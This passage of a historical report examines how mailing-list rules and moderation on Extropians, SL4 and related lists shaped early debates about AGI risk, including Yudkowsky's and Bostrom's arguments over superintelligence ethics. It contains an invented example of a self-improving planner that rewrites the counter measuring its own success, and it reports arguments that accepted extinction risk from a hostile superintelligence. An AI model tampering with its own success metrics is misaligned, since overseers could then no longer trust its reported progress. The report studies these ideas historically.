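# How Mailing-List Rules Shaped Early AGI Researchers' Discussion of Risk

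## The lists, their owners and the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to handle as wide a range of problems as a person. From the 1990s until about 2010, a small circle of programmers, scientists and amateurs discussed how to build one and what it might do to people, largely on a few email lists: Extropians, SL4, the AGI list and the Singularity list. From 2009, much of the conversation moved to the website LessWrong. Each forum had an owner, a person or organisation that controlled its rules and membership. Owners sometimes decided that a subject belonged elsewhere.

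Those decisions raise the question of whether the people building AGI took up safety work later because the people worried about it talked elsewhere. This is plausible, but the surviving messages only partly support it, since some long arguments about safety took place on the AGI list itself.

People were discussing AGI before it had that name. In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalled looking for a title for a book of research papers some time after 2002. His working title was "Real AI", and his colleague Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. People on the older lists wrote "AI" or used phrases like "self-aware AI".

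### Five forums

The Extropians list opened in 1991, according to Extropy Institute, which ran it to promote overcoming human limits through technology. The list's manager, David McFadzean (1996), told new subscribers in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* that artificial intelligence was one of about a dozen subjects, which also included cryonics, nanotechnology and libertarian politics.

According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI and a regular on Extropians, opened SL4 in February 2000, five months before the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). SL4 stands for Shock Level Four, the top level on his scale of how startling a future technology can be before a person can no longer discuss it calmly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as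 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

Goertzel, who had his own AGI projects, ran the AGI list. Messages on it survive from January 2003, and it was still in use in October 2024, when someone signing as Steve replied to the subscriber James Bowery.

Goertzel also ran the Singularity list, which was for discussing the expected point at which smarter-than-human minds make the future hard to predict. The list was in use by October 2006, on the same host as the AGI list.

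Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009, seeded it with his old posts from the blog Overcoming Bias, and opened it to other people's posts in March. A year later Wei Dai recommended it to subscribers of a list he had founded on the philosophy of possible worlds. His message, *everything-list and the Singularity*, described LessWrong as a community blog about human rationality, with the Future of Humanity Institute as a sponsor.

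| Forum | Dates | Owner | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | 1991 to the early 2000s, then a successor list, extropy-chat | Extropy Institute | Scientific, philosophical, artistic and social perspectives on the future |
| SL4 | February 2000; all but silent by March 2011 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Advanced topics about the far end of technology, without the basics |
| AGI list | In use by January 2003, still in use October 2024 | Ben Goertzel | AGI |
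| Singularity list | In use by October 2006 | Ben Goertzel | The Singularity |
| LessWrong | February 2009 to the present | Eliezer Yudkowsky, as founder | Human rationality |

### How an email list worked

An email list forwarded any message sent to its address to every subscriber. According to the guide to Darwin-L, a university-hosted list, new readers could just read or discard whatever arrived. Joining took a few minutes. On the lists Microsoft hosted, a person emailed the server the word SUBSCRIBE with the list's name and their own, answered a confirmation request within 48 hours, and got a welcome message. On Extropians, the welcome message contained the rules.

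A reply normally kept the subject line of the message it answered, with "Re:" in front. Mail programs and web archives grouped such messages into a thread, which might run for weeks. Volume was a constant complaint. The surviving Extropians archive from 1996 onward holds about 130,000 messages over some eight years, or roughly 45 a day. McFadzean's rules were mostly meant to make that volume bearable. Members were to quote only a couple of lines, send no "me-too" messages, and put a prefix such as PHIL: or SCI: in the subject line.

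McFadzean explained that the Extropians software rewrote each message's header so that an ordinary reply went back to the whole list. When someone cross-posts a message, sending it to several lists at once, this default can move the discussion to just one of them without any action by a moderator. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard (2003) sent both SL4 and the AGI list *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a critique of SIAI's guidelines on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. The copy sent through the AGI list directed replies to that list. Twelve days later Samantha (2003) answered on SL4 alone, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, which directed replies to SL4.

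### What an owner could do

The mildest way to limit discussion was a charter, a written statement of what the list was for. *ANNOUNCE: Announcement of new self-aware-AI mailing list* (Menno Rubingh, 1999) invited people to a new list and defined it as a sounding board for those "themselves engaged in constructing (parts of) a self-aware AI". That wording could discourage a philosopher worried about risk without explicitly forbidding anything.

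A list's owner decided how to interpret its charter. In November 2000, subscribers to Extropians argued over whether mysticism and astrology belonged there. Max More (2000), writing as president of Extropy Institute in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, agreed with Yudkowsky that astrology was out of place but thought his view of the list's scope was otherwise too narrow. More added that he would like more talk of practical possibilities. An owner could also divide a list. In *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, More (1998) announced an open list for all topics, including "the basics", and another for paying members who wanted to go deeper.

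Approving new subscribers was a stronger measure. Earlier in November 2000, Extropy Institute began asking non-members who wanted to subscribe for a true name and a telephone number it could verify. In *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, More (2000) defended the rule as temporary, said that people could still post under pseudonyms, and compared the list to a home that strangers should not be free to wreck. Some subscribers thought the rule would kill the list. More replied that a large share of those waiting had complied within a day.

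A moderator could end a thread by announcing that it was over and rejecting further posts on it. Some lists screened every message. On the forum of a psychedelics research organisation, a moderator picked at most five a day, according to MAPS's *An Invitation*. The last resort was a ban. The rules Greg Burch (1998) published for Extropians in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* let the institute remove any subscriber at any time without notice, though as a courtesy it would try to follow a procedure first. The complainant had to identify the offending message and certify that they had tried to settle the matter privately. The loser could appeal to a panel of ordinary members chosen by the institute.

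This kind of ownership was usual but not inevitable. In 1998, no single person controlled the Cypherpunks list, which covered cryptography and civil liberty. Choate (1998) described it as running on four independent, cooperating sites that passed all traffic to one another.

### Capability talk and safety talk

This report sorts discussion mainly into capability talk, which is about how to make an AI more able, and safety talk, which is about how an able AI could do harm and how to prevent it. Topic routing means sending a subject to another list or forum, whether by rule, at a moderator's request or by custom. For example, the charter of Yudkowsky's short-lived Singularitarian list of 1999 referred questions of ethics to the Extropians list.

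The terms are clean and the messages are not. Suppose a subscriber writes this (the message is invented):

> My planner now rewrites its own search code, and it solves the test puzzles twice as fast as last month. Yesterday it also rewrote the routine that counts solved puzzles, so I can't tell whether the speed-up is real. Should I lock that routine, or will that limit how far the program can improve?

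The opening is about capability. One reader may see the tampered counter as a bug, while another sees a small instance of what they fear most, a machine that alters the measure of its own success. The closing question concerns a single design decision that affects both capability and safety. If the list owner sends the thread to a safety list, it may lose the subscribers who know how planners work. If the owner asks the author to split it, the two resulting messages will make little sense apart. Anyone now counting "safety threads" in the archives has the same difficulty classifying it, and the subject line, which would probably mention planners, is little help.

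### The delay claim

The delay claim is that separating the two kinds of talk made AGI engineers take up safety work later than they otherwise would have. It has three links:

1. Rules, moderators or new lists moved safety talk away from the people building AGI.
2. The builders therefore met less of it.
3. Had they met more of it, they would have worked differently.

To show that discussion moved, one needs both a dated rule or request and the threads that followed it. More's 1998 announcement of two Extropians lists is good evidence of what he planned, but only later messages could show whether anyone took basic discussion to one list and in-depth discussion to the other.

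Whether builders met fewer safety arguments depends on who read what, which is harder to establish. The lists shared some readers. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Wei Dai posted to Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and to LessWrong from 2009. A surviving page of the SL4 site notes considerable overlap between the people in its chat room and those in the Extropians' room. Silent readers leave no trace, and Wei Dai learned only in 2010 that many SIAI people had been following his list for years. A subject could therefore move to another list and keep much of its audience. There is also direct evidence against a simple version of the claim that builders met fewer safety arguments. In January 2003 subscribers to the AGI list were debating under the subject line "Friendliness toward humans", and one of them called it the most important issue facing anyone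 moving towards an AGI.

No archive can settle whether builders would have worked differently, because the claim is counterfactual. Goertzel had the same problem when he assessed his own community-building in talking to Muehlhauser, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without it. The closest evidence would be a builder who changed a design or plan after an argument on a list, or one who heard the arguments at length and changed nothing. Other causes also need to be ruled out. Goertzel said the first AGI workshop, in 2006, showed him how many researchers kept quiet about their AGI ambitions because they feared for their reputations. If those researchers weren't on any of the lists, the list owners' rules couldn't have delayed them.

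### What survives

The record of the early Extropians list is close to empty. Burch wrote that for a significant period only institute members and other paying subscribers could use it, and that most of them knew one another. Harvey Newstrom added that subscribers had no right to copy posts to anyone else and that the early days "were not archived", words that Yudkowsky (1999) quoted back with horror in *Re: Nextropians*. The public record starts in the summer of 1996, when More (1996) mentioned in *The Extropian Principles* that posts were now appearing on the archive. By October McFadzean was warning subscribers that anything they wrote would be public. Scraps from the closed years survive elsewhere. In June 1994 James Wilson (1994) forwarded the list's posting statistics to Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, remarking that Extropians had gone quiet since one member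 left. But what subscribers argued about AI before 1996 is mostly lost, so there is no baseline for how builders and worriers talked before there were other lists to send them to.

The later material is in better shape. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* introduces an interface, made with the AI model Claude, for browsing the archive by thread, author, keyword tag or cluster of similar messages. It first covered 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors, then 256,000 messages spanning 20 years after its maker added the successor list. One commenter noted a gap of about a year and a half between the end of an older copy of the original archive and the start of the successor's. The interface can't search by meaning, so a query for "Friendly AI" can miss messages that describe the same worry in other words, and an empty result is weak evidence that nobody raised it. Copies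 of the SL4 and AGI list messages also survive, though Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, offered to pay someone to make the SL4 archive easier to read.

The record is patchy, and participants' later recollections are unreliable on dates. In 1999 Yudkowsky, a regular subscriber, believed that Extropians had begun in 1996, which was five years too late. The public archive starts in 1996, which suggests how the error arose. Burch wrote in 1998 that the list had changed servers a little over three years earlier, in about mid-1995, but More's message about a new server is from July 1996. Either the list moved twice or Burch was a year off. Goertzel later dated the AGI list to 2004, which conflicts with the messages of January 2003.

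Goertzel's 2013 account of how the AGI field formed is also selective. It covers the book, the 2006 workshop and the later conferences, and leaves out the discussion list he owned. He said he made no big push at community-building until 2005, but by then the list's subscribers had been arguing about AGI and its friendliness for at least two years.

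## The Extropians list and its first offshoots, 1998 to 1999

Extropians had the widest scope of the five forums. Between September 1998 and April 1999, its subscribers advertised three narrower lists to one another. One of them, Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list, had a written rule that discussion of ethics should go back to Extropians, so it is an early test of whether an owner's rules separated people who wanted to build AI from people who worried about it.

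### A list for every view of the future

The Extropians welcome message invited "scientific, technological, philosophical, artistic, economic, and social perspectives on the future". It advised newcomers to read for a while before posting, since the topics changed from week to week. In his November 2000 ruling against Yudkowsky's narrower idea of the list, More quoted this text. He thought even some talk of mysticism might be useful, because the word also covers practices such as meditation and yoga. He also wanted practical talk, and posted some exercise suggestions himself.

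With a scope that wide, it is hard to see how anyone could have ruled a message about dangerous AI off topic, but keeping people on any one subject was difficult.

### Hanson's debate on the Singularity

In *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create minds of greater than human intelligence soon, and compared this change, the Singularity, to the rise of human life on Earth. According to the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, conversations about the idea ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. Hanson tried to solve this problem in 1998 by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen did, Vinge responded to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list.

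Hanson invited some eminent people in AI, including Marvin Minsky and the roboticist Hans Moravec, as well as I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. None of the three sent a comment, though no list rule prevented them from doing so.

Most of the comments were about how fast change would come and whether people could understand minds greater than their own. Danger was a minor topic. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote that a superintelligence might end up with values its makers never intended, though only if they made a serious mistake. He saw nothing implausible about a mind whose sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches, except that he couldn't imagine why anyone would build it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would want to dominate people. Vinge was more worried, and hoped for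 a slow transition because it would be much safer. He thought that two states racing each other to superintelligence might cause a real extinction.

In the strangest of the comments, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity rather than to humanity, and that he didn't know whether superintelligences would upgrade people or dismantle them for their atoms. But he also made a design argument that is plainly about safety. He argued that if a programmer gives an AI a fixed goal, such as serving humans, the AI may come to interpret the words differently. "Humans" might include robots, and "serve" might mean exterminate. He therefore wanted an AI to have only goals it had reasoned its way to. If its reasoning went wrong, he expected those goals to collapse and leave it inert.

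Hanson had no authority over the list, but he tried to keep the open discussion to Vinge's version of the idea. On 11 September he wrote that he should probably stop answering Yudkowsky, and offered to discuss other people's versions in a few weeks. About six hours later in the same thread, the programmer Hal Finney raised a problem about goals. He argued that if each machine designs its successor, each successor is a new individual that its creators barely understand. One machine with an odd hobby, such as a superhuman equivalent of inventing anagrams, could direct the skills of all later machines towards it. Yudkowsky replied that there were much less optimistic versions of that disaster. He wrote that an AI should redesign itself one module at a time, with its goal system off limits at first. Once it became smarter than people, he saw no option but to trust it to avoid such stupid errors.

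On 16 September Hanson conceded that his attempt at a focused discussion had failed. He was frustrated with people who preferred their own concept of the Singularity to Vinge's, and he did not try to exclude risk as a subject.

### Two lists in one message

The sharpest argument about AI danger that month began outside Hanson's programme. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told subscribers he was still sure that the Powers, his word for superintelligences, would be ethical. He was no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart, since simple efficiency might require it. He could accept this, and he wrote that his dedication to the Singularity hardly depended on the odds.

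A subscriber who signed as den Otter replied the same day that people couldn't rely on surviving. He wanted them to become superintelligent themselves, by gradually augmenting their minds and uploading them into computers, instead of building AIs. He said they should watch the relevant technologies and get rich enough to set up a research facility. Yudkowsky thought this far too slow, and said he trusted humans even less than AIs. Den Otter replied that people should ask which route was safer rather than which was easier, by comparing the chance of a worldwide disaster during the extra time the human route would take with the chance that AI would end human existence.

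This exchange produced the first offshoot. Mitchell Porter, one of the thirteen commenters, quoted den Otter's plan and announced that he had just created superint, a list for discussing minds and intelligence, natural or artificial, with a focus on what superintelligence is "and how it might be achieved". den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, welcomed it and recommended another list, transtopia, for practical ways to prepare for and survive the Singularity. He thought transtopia would complement superint's more technical approach.

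Transtopia was about getting oneself through the Singularity, which is a different aim from making AI safe, so this was not a clean split between discussion of capability and discussion of safety. Den Otter added that transtopia's subjects were all connected and open for discussion. Neither description included an instruction to take a subject off Extropians, and Porter kept posting there. In *Six theses on superintelligence*, Porter (2001) split the problem into a general theory of how a mind enhances itself, which he assigned to computer science, and a choice of starting conditions, which he called ethical and political. He presented both parts to the Extropians list. The 1998 announcement is good evidence that subscribers already saw two subjects, but it does little to show that they stopped discussing them together.

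### Would a superintelligence be moral?

Meanwhile, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were arguing on the Extropians list about whether greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky held that nobody knew what was objectively right, so people should create something clever enough to find out.

Bostrom objected that everyone on the list already knew some moral truths, such as that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. If so, he argued, it was no longer clear that people should bring about the Singularity no matter what. Delaying it by a year would be right if that dramatically improved everyone's chances of surviving. Yudkowsky answered on 4 December 1998 that if saving people really was the moral thing to do, superintelligences would see this and act on it, and that if they didn't, Bostrom's reasoning must have been wrong. He agreed that it would be "a REAL problem" if morality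 didn't bind superintelligences at all, but saw no way to find out except by trying.

Bostrom objected that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a mind can recognise what is good without being motivated to do it. He wanted designers to build in strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that valued human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and insisted that the AI should look for correct answers rather than a particular set of answers. He argued that designers would make errors in writing the values down, and that those errors would either cancel out or grow as the AI developed. If they defined "human" too rigidly, for example, people might live for an unimaginably long time without being allowed to upload or even relieve their boredom. He gave a 1% chance that such constraints could lead to paradise where the alternative was extermination.

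Bostrom (1998) replied that a superintelligence would be able to work out what people had meant by their moral terms, and that the task was to give it a strong desire to act accordingly. As a safeguard, he suggested a clause that would let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the other rules. When Yudkowsky asked what would happen if they got it wrong, Bostrom answered, "Then possibly we're fucked." He also argued that sparing humanity was sensible insurance even on Yudkowsky's view, in case human life turned out to have great moral value. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

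Yudkowsky's argument about badly written values still reads as a serious warning, but he used it to argue against giving an AI values at all. His alternative depended on moral truth existing and motivating any sufficiently intelligent mind, and he offered little support for either assumption. In January 1999 he admitted that he had no idea what the objective morality was. A day later he suggested defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). Under that definition, nobody could call a superintelligence immoral, whatever it did to people.

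On 25 March Yudkowsky wrote that how the Powers would treat people was "a fifty-fifty coinflip". He told another subscriber that day that he still believed that, with enough superintelligence, he would arrive at the same truth whatever ideas he had started with. But he worried that an early mind, only somewhat beyond human, might run amok before it got that far. Even at that stage, he said, he would trust Elisson, the AI he was planning, over himself, because he knew how its motivational system worked.

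Yudkowsky argued for haste because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology. In a passage that den Otter quoted, he gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of making it. He thought 2020 was a realistic date for a self-improving AI to become a superintelligence, but he expected the war before 2015. At his most optimistic, he thought Elisson might succeed by 2006, while a human could not become the first Power before 2025. He concluded that anyone's best chance of getting what they wanted was to create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence". If he was right, more debate about whether AIs would be hostile could hardly change what anyone should do.

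### The Singularitarian charter

Eleven days later, on 5 April, Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity quickly and needed practical help. It was to open on 11 April (the charter says March, evidently by mistake). He described Extropians as the new list's parent and reported three repeated complaints about it:

- There was too little discussion of practical matters and what to do now.
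- None of the people talking had the resources to do anything.
- There were too many low-quality posts.

On this account, nobody was complaining about too much talk of danger, and Yudkowsky was thinking much more about money. On 29 March he had agreed with a critic, Lyle Burkhead, that Extropianism wasn't about making money, and added that being a Singularitarian currently was. The charter made attracting internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers the list's first priority.

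Yudkowsky approved each member himself. Applicants he didn't know had to send an intended first post, a reason why he should beg them to join, or a description of themselves and their resources. He said standards would depend on supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money, so he expected to admit "any random millionaire" with a slight interest. He feared a crowd of enthusiasts who would argue with every post on ideological grounds until the serious people left. Members could post without a moderator's approval, but he would remove those who strayed off topic and gently refer them to the Extropians list.

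Most posts were meant to be announcements. The charter listed suitable subjects with tags for the subject line, including business ideas, unincorporated projects, requests for resources, ways to popularise the Singularity, and objections to errors in someone's reasoning. Members could discuss technology as part of a business. For instance, they could ask for comments on the AI in their own business plan, or comment on Webmind, the system that Goertzel's company Intelligenesis was building. The charter noted that it had no tag for technology alone.

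It then excluded four kinds of discussion: whether a future is desirable in principle; techniques for personal improvement; philosophy, ethics and morality; and any question that didn't reflect "an immediate choice in achieving a reachable goal". Yudkowsky called such questions entirely legitimate but referred them to the Extropians list. Members could still briefly cite an ethical principle when opposing a specific proposal for immediate action, or as something worth popularising.

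### What an objector could still say

If a member had asked for money to build a self-improving program that traded shares, another could have replied that the program might learn to cheat, or that nobody could switch it off. The charter allowed extended discussion of actual projects and business proposals, and these objections concern whether the design would work as intended. The ethics exception covered purely moral objections if they were short. A member who only wanted to ask whether a superintelligence would care about people had to do so on the Extropians list.

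Someone could also post an essay on general strategy, perhaps arguing that uploading was safer than AI. One person could respond, and the author could answer. After that, anyone who wanted to continue had to move to Extropians or wait at least a week and write a counter-essay of equal quality. Regardless of its other rules, the charter let members argue normally about any Singularity topic too sensitive for public discussion, which could well have included a dangerous AI design.

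The rule is therefore best read as a ban on abstract debate. It shut out discussion of ethics and also much discussion of capabilities, since talk about how minds work was unwelcome unless it was tied to a project.

In practice, though, the ban probably restricted discussion of safety more than discussion of how to build AI. A person with an idea for a better AI could attach it to a business plan. Someone worried about AI usually had nothing so concrete to cite, because nobody had built the kind of machine they feared. Bostrom's and den Otter's arguments were about the motives of imaginary minds and whether to wait, and neither subject fits into a brief citation. The charter's opening words had also committed members to a Singularity "as fast as possible", which ruled out waiting.

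The requirement that members be approved may have mattered more than the list of topics. *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) welcomed silent members if they were trying to bring about the Singularity, but excluded the merely curious on the grounds that their presence would make others less willing to share proprietary ideas. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it, even if they favour only a particular kind of Singularity. That definition could include Bostrom. Den Otter seems less likely to have been admitted, since he had written that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could transcend. Members had the right to oppose a specific proposal, but people who were not admitted could not use it because they never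 saw the proposals.

Posts to the new list were semi-confidential by default. The charter asked members not to publish them, quote them or discuss the ideas in them with friends. Yudkowsky considered posting a weekly summary to Extropians, with names and proprietary ideas removed, and planned to raise it with the members. Because of the confidentiality rule, his rules are far better documented than anything members did under them. He was inconsistent about enforcement, promising in one passage to "actually enforce the topic rules" and saying in another that topic discipline would not be strict.

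The debate continued on Extropians, where it is easier to follow. Three days after the announcement, in the thread about the new list, Burkhead asked whether the Singularity was inevitable. Yudkowsky replied that it wasn't, because humanity might destroy itself first. In November 1999 Yudkowsky was still in what he called a continuing debate with den Otter. By his own account, the two traded posts of 30 kilobytes each until the exchange stopped for no particular reason. In March 2000, a month after opening SL4, he asked den Otter to resume the debate on Extropians. Yudkowsky thus kept hearing the case against his plan for at least eleven months after writing a charter that kept it off his own Singularitarian list. If the charter affected what builders heard, it could only have done so for other members who didn't also read Extropians.

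### Yudkowsky's change of mind

The arguments didn't persuade him quickly. In March 2000, in words den Otter quoted, he accepted a "significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out. He still said that the sooner people faced that chance, the less likely they were to die of something else first.

By December 2004 Yudkowsky had reversed his position. In a message to SL4, he wrote that he had once been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs". His priority now was for someone to build a Friendly AI before someone else hacked together a self-improving machine without that protection, which he thought would be easier. He also rejected his earlier reliance on trial, and said he would start a Friendly AI only if he had made a very strong prediction about its effects.

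The phrase "inevitable benevolence" simplifies what he wrote at the time. In September 1998 he was sure that superintelligences would be ethical but unsure whether people would survive, and by March 1999 he was calling their treatment of people a coin toss. Judging by the messages, his mistake was to trust the machine to find the right values and to consider human extinction acceptable if it did.

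In the same message he asked himself whether he would have been so mistaken if people on Extropians hadn't "bugged" him about the subject, and answered that he would have been. He put more blame on his parents and others who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He still thought that claim was false about people, but said that defending himself against it had primed him to make the opposite error about AIs. Nobody can check this recollection of motives from five years earlier, but it casts some doubt on the delay claim, which assumes that builders would have changed course sooner if they had heard more warnings. Yudkowsky, who was planning an AI of his own, heard Bostrom's warning in detail in 1998 and was still arguing for speed in 2000.

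## SL4, a list for advanced topics only

On his first list, the Singularitarian list of 1999, Yudkowsky favoured messages that served a practical project and sent discussions of ethics back to the Extropians list. Ten months later he opened SL4, where messages had to be advanced instead. AI design and AI safety were both in scope because they were advanced subjects, but beginners' questions about them were out of scope.

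### The five shock levels

On the shock-level scale, which Yudkowsky published in 1999, each level stands for the technologies that a person can take in stride.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | Technology already in everyday use |
| 1 | Virtual reality |
| 2 | Medicine that stops people dying of old age |
| 3 | AI as intelligent as a person |
| 4 | Minds far beyond human intelligence, and the end of life as people know it |

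Someone could therefore be quite comfortable with the idea of AGI and still be a level short of the list's name.

In October 2000 Yudkowsky explained on Extropians that the scale was supposed to measure what no longer shocked a person, not what they knew about. Someone at level two should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at about minus three, because pyramids could still impress them. But he conceded that nearly everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated people, and said he should probably revise the document to match.

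*Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, from the Foresight Institute, told readers they had probably found their level when the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones looked flaky. The institute, which promoted nanotechnology, saw the scale partly as a way to help people move up the levels, and suggested rewording level-four ideas to make them easier for newcomers. The SL4 list instead made the top level its entry requirement.

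The blog post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* assumed that higher shock levels are more correct. It treated this as a puzzle because people tend to move up the scale as they learn, but a rational person shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimates will move. The post's explanation was that people picture only the most likely future. Suppose a novice gives a 20% chance each to molecular manufacturing, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion, while a better-informed person gives them 70%, 8%, 1% and 1%. Both expect an average of 0.8 new technologies, but the novice pictures a future with none of them and the better-informed person pictures one with molecular manufacturing, which looks like a higher shock level. Commenters objected that the scale measured comfort rather than belief. One added that only people on the higher levels consider those levels more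 correct.

SL4 had an entry bar. By Yudkowsky's definition, a person who thought calmly about superintelligence belonged on the list even if they concluded that it was a long way off, or that nobody could make it friendly. But enthusiasts might easily have taken that person for someone who hadn't caught up with the subject.

### Opening and rules

Some people on the Extropians list already wanted it filtered. On 5 February 2000 Julian Assange (2000), who later founded WikiLeaks, asked whether the list had a moderated version without the "area 51 debutantes", among others. SL4 opened that month, if the later timeline is right, and was certainly running by 12 March, when a subscriber called Patrick forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy had warned that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations.

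Three weeks later Greg A, the head of a small automation company, replied that people should use technology such as his company's to extend their control of the universe, while restraining the technology's growth enough to stay human. His working example was a telephone service with the secretarial skills of a high-school intern. SL4 was therefore discussing extinction within weeks of opening, but the discussion was not yet very advanced.

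By September 2002 the list had about 200 readers and strict posted rules. Its policy was "not to rehash the basics". If the list had already discussed a subject, or if posters should already know about it, Yudkowsky might politely refer them to the archives or to another list. Someone still unsure whether humans had evolved or arrived by flying saucer could read SL4, but would probably not post more than once. New subscribers were to read the list for a week, or look through old messages, before posting. The rules banned one-line replies and told people to check their spelling, on the grounds that a minute's work could save 200 readers two seconds each, or more than six minutes in all.

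One subscriber complained that he had expected a moderator to be a sheepdog herding stray members, but found a sniper picking them off. The rules quoted this approvingly as the list's exact philosophy. Yudkowsky did use his moderation powers, most contentiously when he banned the AI researcher Richard Loosemore in 2006.

These rules didn't exclude any subject merely because it concerned danger. A question about risk, such as "Why would an AI want to hurt anyone?", might count as basic, but so might a question about programming, such as "How would you make a program learn?" However, the list's owner decided what was basic, and he was bound to expect posters to know a good deal of his own work already.

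### Why Yudkowsky limited topics

Yudkowsky disliked barriers to joining a general list, even though he had approved every member of the Singularitarian list himself. In November 2000 he was among those who thought Extropy Institute's identity checks would kill the Extropians list, which he valued chiefly as a meeting place for futurists. He thought the list needed moderators who were less reluctant to use their power, and someone to vet each newcomer's first five messages. SL4's published rules likewise dealt almost entirely with what people posted.

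Yudkowsky gave his clearest defence of topic limits in August 2001, after an Extropians subscriber described how another list had collapsed into a fight. He resolved to cut off any discussion of racism or sexism at once on the lists he moderated. He wrote that lists are "*allowed to stay on-topic*", and that even if someone somewhere has a moral duty to think about an issue today, there are other lists for it. He called racism a real problem and saluted the people who fought it.

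The argument works well for racism, which had little to do with SL4's subject and which people could discuss in plenty of other forums. It would be weaker for an objection to AI, because the people best able to answer the objection or act on it might all be on the list where it was off-limits. Yudkowsky didn't apply the argument to AI safety in that message, and he had no need to on SL4, since safety was one of the topics he most wanted to discuss.

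When Yudkowsky announced SL4's first online chat in February 2002, he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list and warned that he might moderate the chat too, though he wasn't yet sure whether live conversation needed it. The chat room ended up more relaxed than the list. By about 2004, SL4's chat page described it as "sometimes newbie-friendly", unlike the list, and cautioned that whoever answered a question might be a visitor who thought the Singularity was a kind of fish. Newcomers with a basic worry about AI could therefore raise it in the chat room, but not on the list, where people wrote out their arguments at length.

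### Goertzel and Yudkowsky on Friendly AI

The rule was best tested when a builder and a critic of his views met on the list. In the autumn of 2000 a subscriber asked Goertzel, who was building Webmind, whether he worried about runaway AI or about people misusing it. Goertzel answered on 1 October that he had no big concerns about AIs becoming evil for reasons of their own, but did worry about evil humans using them. He argued that an AI on the internet wouldn't grow up among predators and prey and would do well by being useful to people, so it would have no built-in urge for aggression. He said he didn't know what would happen once AIs were no longer mainly servants.

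He attached several pages of his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, which were less relaxed. A programmer could make a Webmind compassionate, he wrote, by making it happier when it sensed that others were happy. His simulations supported his hunch that this would make a community of Webminds more intelligent, because each would want to give the others its best answers. But one selfish Webmind would have an advantage in such a community, and people who noticed this would release more selfish ones. No authority could prevent it, since nobody owns the internet. He could see only one remedy, which was for compassionate Webminds to shun selfish ones, even at some disadvantage to themselves. To do that they would have to recognise selfishness from the outside, and Webminds would learn to fool one another.

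The excerpt also describes the company's internal technical email list, where long threads about Webmind morality ran alongside bug reports, Java programming questions and arguments over new features. This is Goertzel's own account, written for publication. If it is accurate, people building an AGI were already discussing its morals at work, on a list where no outside owner could interfere.

The next day Brian Atkins, a director of SIAI, forwarded the whole message to Extropians, where he was arguing with Eugene Leitl. Goertzel's views therefore reached a critic on the older list despite SL4's entry bar. Leitl had come to favour a temporary halt to AI work, a position he said he would never have dreamed of holding before the debate. He replied that he didn't consider SIAI much of a threat, because it had few resources and rejected evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation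 and selection. He was more afraid of military research and of people who might use such algorithms to write self-spreading programs.

On 24 October Yudkowsky told Extropians that Goertzel had read his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and that the two had traded comments about Friendly AI on SL4. They were putting off a more complex discussion until Yudkowsky had read the new documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel had read an unpublished section on Friendly AI. They disagreed mainly about how quickly an AI would grow more intelligent. Goertzel expected slow growth within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise more likely, and hoped Goertzel would at least agree that it made sense to design for one. Because their argument about safety depended on the details of each other's designs, it would have been awkward to continue on a list that allowed only AI design or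 only safety.

On 6 November Yudkowsky admitted to an Extropians subscriber that he used to be "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had assumed that morality was objective, but said he had got over this. The reversal he described in 2004 was therefore well under way during SL4's first year, though he didn't say which discussions had changed his mind.

The exchange resumed in January 2001, in messages that Goertzel (2001), in *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, collected on his website. He headed them "To sysopmind", and SL4's address was at sysopmind.com, so they very probably went to the list. Goertzel began by granting much of Yudkowsky's case. AIs wouldn't have to fight for mates or escape predators, and they could examine their own minds and remove what they disliked, so they would probably be far less aggressive and jealous than people. He doubted that this would keep them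 friendly. He expected them to drift into indifference, for two reasons:

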